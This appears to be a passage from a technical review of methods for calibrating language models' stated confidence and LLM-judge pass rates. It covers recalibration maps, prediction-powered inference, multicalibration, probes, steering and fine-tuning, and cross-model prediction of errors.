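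With only two groups, the map is the straight line through two points. The slope is a = (0.405 + 0.201) / (2.944 − 1.386) ≈ 0.389, and the intercept is b = 0.405 − 0.389 × 2.944 ≈ −0.740. A stated confidence of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.595, which the map converts to 0.389 × 4.595 − 0.740 ≈ 1.05, or a corrected confidence of about 0.74. A stated confidence of 0.87 becomes 0.50, so a user should expect answers given at that level to be right about half the time.

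The model in this example had never stated 0.99 before, so the 0.74 assumes that the line continues beyond the data. With more than two groups, the points rarely lie exactly on a line, so a standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the a and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular curve, only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. It starts with the share of right answers at each confidence level. Wherever that share falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighboring levels and gives them their combined share, repeating until no falls remain. Suppose the model also reported 0.90 as often as 0.95, and 65% of its answers at 0.90 were right. That is higher than the 60% at 0.95, so the two levels merge and both become 0.625. Reports of 0.80 still become 0.45.

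The result is a staircase, which can follow shapes that a two-number formula cannot. But every merge removes a difference between the model's original confidence levels. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the number of different confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one.

None of the three maps works best everywhere. Isotonic regression often gave the largest improvement on math questions in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), while Platt scaling did best in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). *Wired for Overconfidence* compared the maps on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A small Llama model started with an ECE of 0.176, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.021, Platt scaling to 0.026 and isotonic regression to 0.078. A fourth method, histogram binning, which replaces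 each report with the past accuracy of reports in the same range, raised the ECE to 0.232. Anyone fitting a map should therefore set aside some labeled cases to check that it helps.

These maps can also correct a report that contains no number, if someone first converts its wording into a number. Readers may interpret the same phrase differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* represents the confidence an answer's wording conveys as a distribution. It applies Platt scaling to the distribution's average, keeps the measure of how much readers agree, and rewords the answer to convey the corrected confidence.

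### How many labels a map needs

Collecting labeled cases usually takes most of the effort in fitting a map. Ma and colleagues measured how many cases are enough. Their main confidence signal was the average probability that the model assigned to the words and digits of its final answer. This signal differs from verbalized confidence, but it is just as prone to overconfidence, and the same maps apply to it.

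Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 35.0% of GSMHard, a set of math problems with large numbers, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.622. Isotonic regression reduced that to 0.064. The researchers also asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. With this confidence measure, ECE fell from 0.333 to 0.087 with Platt scaling and to 0.057 with isotonic regression.

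Those figures come from maps fitted on 919 labeled problems, but about 50 were enough to get most of the benefit, with large gains on all three of the study's question sets. The hardest set needed the fewest examples, because overconfidence shows up only in wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gets 82.4% of the easier GSM8K problems right, so 50 random problems contain about nine errors, compared with about 32 on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting more errors when labels are scarce. Whoever fits the map would then have to give those errors less weight, or the corrected confidence would be too low.

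Shen tested eleven small models on TruthfulQA and on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, using 200 labels for each task. The table shows four of the 22 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | AUROC of raw reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.477 |
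| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.629 |

The models with the least accurate reports improved most. This is partly because models of all sizes typically stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00, so weaker models had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy to correct.

However, 50 or 200 labels calibrate only one model on one task. Shen also tried sharing temperatures across the 14 combinations of model and task that a temperature can calibrate. A single temperature for all of them left an average ECE of 0.157, and a separate one for each task left 0.155. Only a separate temperature for each model on each task did much better, at 0.072. A company that uses five models for ten tasks may therefore need 50 calibration sets, and new ones when the models or the questions change.

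### Better numbers, same ranking

The main limit of these maps, shown in the last column of the table, is that they can reduce calibration error without making a model's reports any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling cut Gemma3-1B's ECE on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030 but left its AUROC at 0.516, barely better than chance. No Platt map with a positive slope could have changed that AUROC. The much more accurate Gemma3-12B had the same problem, getting 89.2% of the ARC questions right but with an AUROC of only 0.509.

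Suppose the model is more confident in answer A than in answer B. A strictly increasing map gives a higher output for a higher input, so A still has the higher confidence after the correction. Answers that had equal confidence before still have equal confidence afterwards. AUROC depends only on how the confidences in each pair compare, so it can't change. A user who has time to check the 30 least certain answers will check the same 30 as before.

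Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing when its slope is positive. All 22 slopes that Shen fitted were positive, so none of those maps can change the order of the reports or the AUROC. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties, but it can't reverse the order of two reports.

A negative slope would reverse the ranking. Ma and colleagues found one among their 15 Platt maps, a slope of −0.30 for Qwen3-4B on a set of simple word problems. This would mean the model was right less often when it was more confident. But because the model solved about 94% of these problems, the slope depends on a small number of errors and may only be noise.

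Calibration is useful even when it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, because it lets a user choose a sensible cutoff. Suppose a clinic can accept one wrong answer in five. From raw reports, it can't tell whether to require a stated confidence of 85% or 99%. If the reports are calibrated, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time, so the clinic can set its cutoff there.

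Shen also tests whether a cutoff is safe enough to rely on. The test uses the errors above the cutoff among the 200 labeled questions to calculate the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced them. If that rate is below the allowed maximum, the system may answer on its own above the cutoff. At a maximum of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations passed. One was Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, which could answer 43.6% of the questions itself and got 14.2% of those wrong.

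None passed when the maximum error rate was 10%. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on ARC was 8.1%, but 200 labels were too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. So a few dozen labels may be enough to correct an average, but a guarantee about the error rate can take many more.

The ranking limit applies only to recalibrators that use nothing but the stated confidence. *Pinocchio* includes a recalibrator that also uses response length, so two answers with a stated confidence of 90% can end up with different corrected values. An external recalibrator can use any other information about the case, including the output of a second model trained to predict the first one's errors.

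### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" has no confidence score to rescale, so it must be corrected another way. Developers often use a language model to grade many answers and then report the share that passed. The arithmetic is the same if the model grades its own work.

A judge can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one, so the correction requires two measurements from a sample that people have also graded. *Sensitivity*, q1, is the share of right answers that the judge passes. *Specificity*, q0, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge's pass rate is

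p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

The first term is the right answers that pass and the second is the wrong answers that slip through. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ, which gives a formula that statisticians proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true share of right answers is then (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727. We can check this by counting passes: 727 right answers produce about 691 and 273 wrong ones produce about 109, for a total of 800.

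This judge overrates weak systems the most. When 30% of a system's answers are right, the judge passes 56.5%, an error of more than 26 points instead of seven. It also understates the differences between systems, so a real improvement of 10 points looks like 5.5.

The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. About 109 of the 800 passes are wrong, and the formula doesn't show which ones.

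The formula also becomes unstable as q0 + q1 approaches 1. At exactly 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its pass rate doesn't depend on how many are right. When the sum is just above 1, the formula divides by a very small number, which magnifies measurement errors. If q0 and q1 are both 0.55 and the judge passes 60% of answers, the formula gives an impossible true rate of 150%.

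The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another, shows how fast this gets worse. Let n be the number of answers that only the judge grades, and let m1 and m0 be the numbers of right and wrong answers in the sample graded by people. Then

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

In the example, with 1,000 answers and a graded sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.727 ± 0.09. If the sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the same amount of grading would give an interval of about ± 0.40, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

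If people are going to grade 200 answers anyway, they could ignore the judge and report the share they found correct. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% before the formula gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone, even if the judge grades unlimited answers. None of the seven judges they tested met the requirement on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

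### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction, *Prediction-powered inference*, avoids the division. It subtracts the human pass rate from the judge's pass rate on the graded sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the remaining answers. If people grade 200 answers and pass 146 of them while the judge passes 160, the judge's rate is seven points too high. If the judge passes 80% of the remaining answers, the corrected rate is 73%.

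A tuned version, called PPI++, also decides how much weight the judge deserves:

θ = h + λ(p − j)

Here h is the share of the graded sample that people passed, j is the share of the same sample that the judge passed, and p is the judge's pass rate on the other answers. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives h alone. The best value of λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, so a poor judge gets a low weight and does little harm to the estimate.

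Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples even the untuned version has lower variance than the division formula, unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the division formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of the votes as the graded sample. The division formula gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range. Ordinary prediction-powered inference gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44, and PPI++ gave 0.27 to 0.30.

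Those graded samples contained only 41 to 49 votes, which by the usual formula would give an interval about 0.25 wide without any judge. The judges in this test were too weak to add anything, and PPI++ did better mostly because it gave them little weight.

One advantage of the division formula is that it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the graded sample and the new answers. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge is too generous by the same amount on both, but Lee and colleagues point out that this amount changes with the true pass rate. If the judge in the example were then used on the system that is right 30% of the time, subtracting the same seven points from 56.5% would give about 49%, while the division formula would still give 30%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people grade a random sample of the answers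 in question, and the division formula may be better when they have to reuse an old sample.

### Biases that differ between groups

A single map assumes that the bias is the same for every case with the same stated confidence. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and reports 80% confidence in each choice. It is right 65% of the time when it chooses the longer answer and 95% of the time when it chooses the shorter one. If it makes both choices equally often, it is right 80% of the time overall and its ECE is zero. A single map would leave its reports unchanged, even though each one is off by 15 points.

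One remedy is to fit several maps. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) clusters cases by their content and stated confidence, then fits a separate Platt map to each cluster. But one case can belong to many overlapping groups. For example, in a single comparison, a judge might favor long answers, answers shown first and answers from its own model family.

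*Multicalibration* requires reports to be calibrated within all of these groups at once. Let f be the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines the bias for a group g as the largest average error in any band I of confidence:

bias(g) = max over I of |E[Y − f, given that the case is in g and f is in I]|

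A multicalibrated judge has at most a small bias in every group, though the requirement is looser for rare groups. The usual procedure finds a group where confidence is still too high or too low on average, adjusts it for those cases, and repeats until it finds no more such groups.

Because this correction uses more than the stated confidence, it can improve the ranking. In the example, it would change half of the 80% reports to 65% and the other half to 95%, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.73. It can also reverse a verdict. If a judge gives the first answer a 55% chance in a group where the judge's figures are usually 10 points too high, the correction lowers the figure to 45% and the second answer wins.

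The paper's method, CallM, starts from the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ in content. It doesn't require anyone to specify the biases in advance. The researchers tested it on five sets of comparisons with a 30-billion-parameter judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and measured the remaining calibration error for three known biases.

| Bias | Median reduction with CallM | Best median reduction with another method |
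|---|---|---|
| Position (favoring an answer for being shown first or second) | 64% | 36% |
| Verbosity (favoring longer answers) | 60% | 22% |
| Family (favoring the judge's own model family) | 46% | 31% |

The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Some of the other methods in the table were at a disadvantage because they only swap or interleave the answers and don't learn from human labels. Single maps fitted to labels are a fairer comparison, and CallM had a lower error than those maps in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

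It needs far more data than a single map does. The datasets ranged from 709 comparisons to about 74,000, and the gains were generally largest on the large ones. Another method did better in three cases, all on the two smallest datasets, though two of those were close. Fifty labels can be enough to detect that a judge is overconfident on average, but are too few to measure how its overconfidence varies across dozens of groups.

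CallM also can't correct a bias if its inputs contain no trace of either the errors or the group they affect. It worked better when the people correcting the judge knew which biases to look for, though the judge itself needed no information about them. When the researchers added labels for position, length and model family to CallM's inputs, the remaining verbosity error fell by about another 32% on average, and the error for the other two biases fell on every dataset where they measured it.

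## Using outside evidence to correct the report inside the model

On the third view, where a correction happens matters less than whether evidence of past errors reaches the process that produces the model's report. That process can then combine the evidence with whatever the model has computed about the current case.

For the model that states 90% and is right 70% of the time, a map fitted on its record lowers every 90% to 70%. If the model's reasoning or activations also contain information that separates its better answers from its worse ones, a combined method could state 80% for some answers and 60% for others. The average would still be right, and a user could see which answers to check.

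### Showing the model its own record

The simplest way to deliver the evidence is to put it in the prompt. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, have a model play a scored game and then show it the results. The model answers 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA and states a confidence c each time. It scores

right answer: 30 × log₂(4c)

wrong answer: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3)

A guess at 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time averages about 19 points a question if it states 70% and 13 if it states 90%.

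A program then logs each round of the game, giving the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score, followed by the running accuracy, the running average confidence and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." This text goes before every new question, and an instruction to think step by step goes after the question. The weights don't change, so the method works on models that customers can access only through a text interface.

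Fang and colleagues tested four models on general knowledge, trivia and math. The average ECE fell by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. The table also shows results for three other prompting methods and for each half of REHEARSE alone.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Agreement among five answers | 60.5% | 0.296 | 0.678 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 63.4% | 0.218 | 0.668 |
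| Listing facts, then reflecting | 70.0% | 0.221 | 0.683 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| REHEARSE (record and reasoning) | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement, largely because it made the answers more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B solved 12.8% of the GSM8K math problems when asked directly and 85.1% with reasoning, so its confidence went from far too high to roughly accurate. The record lowered the average ECE from 0.166 to 0.130, a useful gain but much smaller than 58%. It also slightly lowered the AUROC. The record seems to have shifted the models' general level of confidence, as an external recalibrator would, without helping them pick out their wrong answers.

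The game's length and scoring rule made little difference. Ten rounds worked about as well as 50. Fang and colleagues also tried a score that adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. This rule isn't proper, although they call it that, because a model with a better-than-even chance of being right maximizes its expected score by always stating the highest confidence allowed. Even so, the average ECE was only about 0.011 worse. The models were probably responding to the comparison of their confidence with their accuracy, not to the incentives in the score.

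The study leaves out fitted maps because they need labeled cases, but its game also needs labels, in the form of an answer key for its 50 questions. Ma and colleagues found that about 50 labels give a map most of its benefit. A fair test would fit a map to the same 50 game answers and apply it to the same new questions. The map would also use less compute, because the record adds 1,500 to 3,000 tokens to every prompt.

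### Steering the report toward an internal signal

A second way to deliver the evidence is through the activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* first asks three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions, with no mention of confidence. The researchers record how often each model gets each question right and train a linear probe to predict this success rate from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

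Another probe predicts the model's stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The model therefore contains a fairly accurate signal of its chance of success, but the direction that governs its stated confidence is almost unrelated to that signal.

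Stated confidence may still be informative, because two perpendicular probes can give related outputs if the activations tend to vary along both directions together. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B forms an evaluation of its answer while answering and retrieves it when asked how confident it is. When they moved the stored activations from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. It is less clear what the evaluation measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links the stated number more closely to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. A probe is useful for correction if its signal is more accurate than the stated number, whether or not the signal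 amounts to self-knowledge.

The researchers change the model's stated confidence with a *steering vector*. To build it, they ask the model for its confidence under 11 instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, then subtract the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence. Adding the vector during generation raises the stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowers it. On math problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% at a strength of 0.75, and 18% at −0.75.

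The correction then takes three steps:

1. The probe predicts the success rate on the new question, and an isotonic map fitted on labeled questions corrects the prediction.
2. A lookup curve gives the steering strength that produces this confidence on average. For a target of 40%, Llama would need a strength of about −0.17.
3. The model states its confidence while a program applies that strength.

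Steering reduced ECE on math problems from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But each report is an average over 50 steered responses, and it concerns the model's ability to solve a question, not whether a particular answer is right. The steered number is a copy of the probe's prediction, which has already passed through a fitted map. Anyone able to steer the activations could read that prediction directly, so steering helps only people who can see only the model's text.

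The same gap appears outside quiz questions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes on models that forecast world events were much better calibrated than the models' stated probabilities. Probes can also help check a model's stated reasons, which a fitted map can't correct. When the researchers removed an influential news source from the prompt, the forecast often changed while the written reasoning did not. Changes in the forecast correlated at 0.57 with changes in the probes' readings and at 0.22 with changes in the reasoning.

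### A circuit edit against a fitted map

An activation edit is worth the effort only if it does something a map can't. *Wired for Overconfidence* allows a direct comparison of the two. The study looked for the components that inflate confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. It took answers that were wrong but confident, replaced each with the true answer, asked the model for its confidence again, and traced which parts of the network accounted for the drop. A small *circuit*, or set of connected components, produced most of the effect. Cutting its 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the internal preference for high numbers.

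The researchers then edited the ten most important components in two ways. Ablation replaces a component's output with a fixed average, and steering subtracts part of the difference that the true answers made. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of ordinary maps.

| Model and question set | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
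| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

Platt scaling did better than both edits in every row, and ablation barely helped on MMLU. The comparison isn't exact, because Platt scaling had between about 1,800 and 7,100 labels, far more than it needs, while the steering column shows the best of several strengths, chosen on the test data. But Platt scaling requires only two fitted numbers, whereas the edits require the model's weights, a search through its components and an intervention at every report. If the goal is only a lower ECE, Platt scaling is the better choice. The edits are still good evidence of where the inflation comes from, which is what the study aimed to explain.

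A control experiment suggests why the edits have no advantage. When the researchers swapped in a different wrong answer of the same type, the internal preference for high confidence fell by 7.7 points, almost as much as the 8.5 points with the true answer. The circuit seems to respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and hardly at all to whether it is correct, so turning it down lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers.

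### Editing only the answers that look wrong

Edits can do more than a map when a probe decides where to apply them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3-4B solve math problems and then say "yes" or "no" to whether it was confident. It said yes 97.5% of the time. After each answer, a probe estimates the chance p that a "yes" would be wrong. If p is at least 0.5, a program multiplies the output of each of 128 later attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, by

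1 + (g − 1)p

where g is a number learned for that head. With g = 0.5 and p = 0.8, for example, the head keeps 60% of its output. If p is below 0.5, nothing changes.

The edit changed 82.2% of the "yes" reports on wrong answers to "no," but it also did this to 10.8% of the reports on right answers. ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117 and AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903. No increasing function of the original confidence could have raised the AUROC. The effect was weaker on Gemma3-4B, where the edit corrected 52.5% of the wrong "yes" reports and AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.817.

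The new information comes from the probe, which Li and colleagues trained on labeled math answers. An external recalibrator with access to the activations could use the same p. The result still shows that outside evidence can improve the ranking of a model's own reports, as well as their average, when that evidence includes information about each case.

### Training the model to state the signal

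Probes and edits must run every time the model reports, but Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use a probe only during training. They fit the probe on graded answers to 10,000 trivia questions. They then have the model answer each training question 20 times and replace the confidence in each response with the probe's score. In one response, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, which the researchers replaced with 66. Another model checks that the wording still suits the new number. The researchers then fine-tune the model's base version on 10,000 of these edited responses.

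The results for Qwen3-14B appear below. All the methods learned from TriviaQA, and the last two columns average three other sets of factual questions.

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic map | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuning on success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
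| Fine-tuning on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuning on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The map did as well as any other method on TriviaQA itself, but on the other datasets its ECE was more than twice that of the model trained on probe scores.

The success-rate row is the most informative for the third view. A question's success rate estimates the model's chance of being right more accurately than the probe score does, yet it made a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe score because the score depends only on information in the activations. Success rates also vary for reasons that the activations don't reflect, and a model can only memorize that variation question by question. If this is right, outside evidence has to be both accurate and in a form that the model can connect to its own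 state.

Training on probe scores has only a modest advantage over training directly against an answer key. ConfTuner, which uses an answer key, came close on ECE and had a better AUROC, but its stated confidence was less consistent. In 28.0% of its responses that gave a confidence both during the reasoning and at the end, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

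The probe is better at identifying questions the model can answer than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Its AUROC on the latter task was only 0.650. It also misses firm misconceptions. In a multiple-choice test, when the model picked the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67.

### Changing the words

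*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (RALC) rewords answers to convey a corrected confidence. It represents the confidence a sentence conveys as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with an average and a concentration, which is higher when readers agree more. If readers take "It is almost certainly Paris" to mean 90% on average, with a concentration of 20, the distribution is Beta(18, 2). If a Platt map then lowers the average to 70%, the target for the reworded answer becomes Beta(14, 6), which keeps the concentration at 20.

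RALC then searches a list of hedging phrases, each with its own distribution. It shortlists the 30 phrases whose averages are closest to the target, picks the five whose whole distributions fit best, and gives them to a language model that rewrites the answer. With a map fitted on 30% of each question set, this lowered a version of ECE on the remaining questions by 38–43%, or by 45–59% when the starting confidence came from agreement among 20 sampled answers. Simply telling the model to hedge did worse. Giving the rewriter the target distribution without the phrases also did worse. It preserved the meaning equally well but matched the target less closely.

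Three small language models rated the phrases and judged the rewritten answers in place of human readers. The researchers checked these models against human ratings, but people may still read a different level of confidence in an answer tuned to the models.

### What the methods still need

Combining the two remedies does not remove the need for known outcomes, and it often adds a need for access to the model.

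| Method | Outcomes it uses | Access to weights or activations |
|---|---|---|
| REHEARSE | Answer key for 50 game questions | None |
| Steering toward the internal signal | Success rates on training and validation questions | At every report |
| Circuit edit | True answers to questions the model got wrong | At every report |
| Probe-triggered edit | Graded answers to math problems | At every report |
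| Fine-tuning on probe scores | Graded answers to 10,000 questions | During training only |
| RALC | 30% of each question set | None if it starts from wording or sampled answers |

The steering method from Nikas and colleagues comes closest to an exception, because it finds its directions without a record of the model's errors, but it helped only sporadically.

Of the combined methods, a customer with a text interface can use only REHEARSE or RALC, and could instead fit an ordinary recalibration map with the same labels. The map is enough for someone who needs only an accurate number on a familiar task. The combined methods are easier to justify when the corrected report must appear in the model's own text, or when a probe can add information about individual answers. A probe can do this only if the activations reveal errors that an observer could not predict from the question, the answer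 and the model's record.

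## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outside observer?

A major advantage of correcting the model itself depends on whether the model has privileged access to its own errors. If it does, an external recalibrator that works from the stated number and the past record misses information that the model could use.

A model can describe itself accurately without having privileged access. If it reports that it is bad at long multiplication, it may be repeating claims about language models from its training text, and another model could report the same thing. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test: a model has access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. In practice, the researchers give the stronger model many examples of the first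 model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites evidence for and against the claim that models have this advantage, which it calls the privileged access hypothesis.

A model might win this comparison only because it is the better predictor in general, or because its own behavior is easy to predict. Testing two models, A and B, in both directions removes both problems:

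self-advantage = [(A on A) + (B on B) − (A on B) − (B on A)] / 2

"A on B" is A's score when predicting facts about B. On each side of the subtraction, each model predicts once and is predicted once, so differences in how well the models predict and how easy they are to predict cancel out.

### Predicting which answers are right

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test on correctness in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct, training each predictor on about 10,000 graded answers from the target model. The predictor saw only the question in one version and also saw the target's answer in the other.

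| Predictor | Target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Llama predicted its own results from the question alone with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Over all four pairings, self-prediction was 0.15 percentage points less accurate than prediction by the other model. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting "right" would have done about as well. On AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, self-prediction was better by only about 0.01.

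When the predictors saw the answers, the self-advantage was −1.75 points of accuracy and −0.017 of AUROC. Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right. An observer that knows the right answer can recognize an error without knowing how the model made it.

Fine-tuning might have hidden some of the models' self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models predict their own and each other's results without training. The average AUROC was 0.685 for self-prediction and 0.694 for predicting other models. Qwen3-8B predicted every model's results best, including its own, but it scored lower on its own answers (0.794) than on any other model's (0.819 to 0.844).

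A likely reason is that a model with a false belief uses the same belief to answer the question and to check the answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first one's answer. The method needs no labels and only one pass through the second model. In 14 of 15 comparisons on GSM8K, it was better than the first model's own uncertainty at choosing which questions to route to another model.

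Simple agreement between models can also predict errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared two ways of predicting a model's errors on MMLU: how often 100 of its own samples agreed, and whether two models from other families gave the same answer. For Mistral-7B, the outside models had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.699 for its own samples. For Phi-3-mini, the two methods were about equal (0.801 and 0.809). The comparison somewhat favors the outside models, because the method picks the largest available model from each family. For Qwen2.5-7B, two large outside models beat its own samples, but a typical pair was not significantly better.

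### Learning from other models' records

If self-knowledge adds so little, a predictor might do better with more records. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, with each answer labeled by model, and called the result a generalized correctness model. The table compares it with models that predict their own results on MMLU.

| Target | Predictor | ECE | AUROC |
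|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Itself, untrained | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself, trained on its own record | 0.029 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | 8B model trained on eight records | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained on its own record | 0.035 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B model trained on eight records | 0.021 | 0.867 |

The 8B model's confidence estimates were far better than Llama's own untrained ones, although Llama is almost nine times its size. When the error rate was capped at 5%, using the 8B model's estimates instead of Llama's gave 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions a system can answer without abstaining).

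Much of that gap comes from training, as the second row shows. Once Llama had trained on its own record, its ECE was nearly the same as the 8B model's, but the 8B model still had the better AUROC. The 8B model had also seen about eight times as many graded answers, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of a larger record than for a lack of self-knowledge. That may be enough reason to choose an external recalibrator, since an outsider can collect records from many models, and a model's self-knowledge would have to help more than those records do.

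Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find the source of the improvement. When given only the question, the predictor trained on eight records was about 2 points more accurate than the one trained on a single record, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Adding the chosen answer raised accuracy by 7 points with eight records and 4 points with one. The eight records seem to have taught the predictor to use its own knowledge of the subject to judge an answer. Adding the full response helped again, because the wording of an answer gives clues to whether it is right. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4" may differ in reliability.

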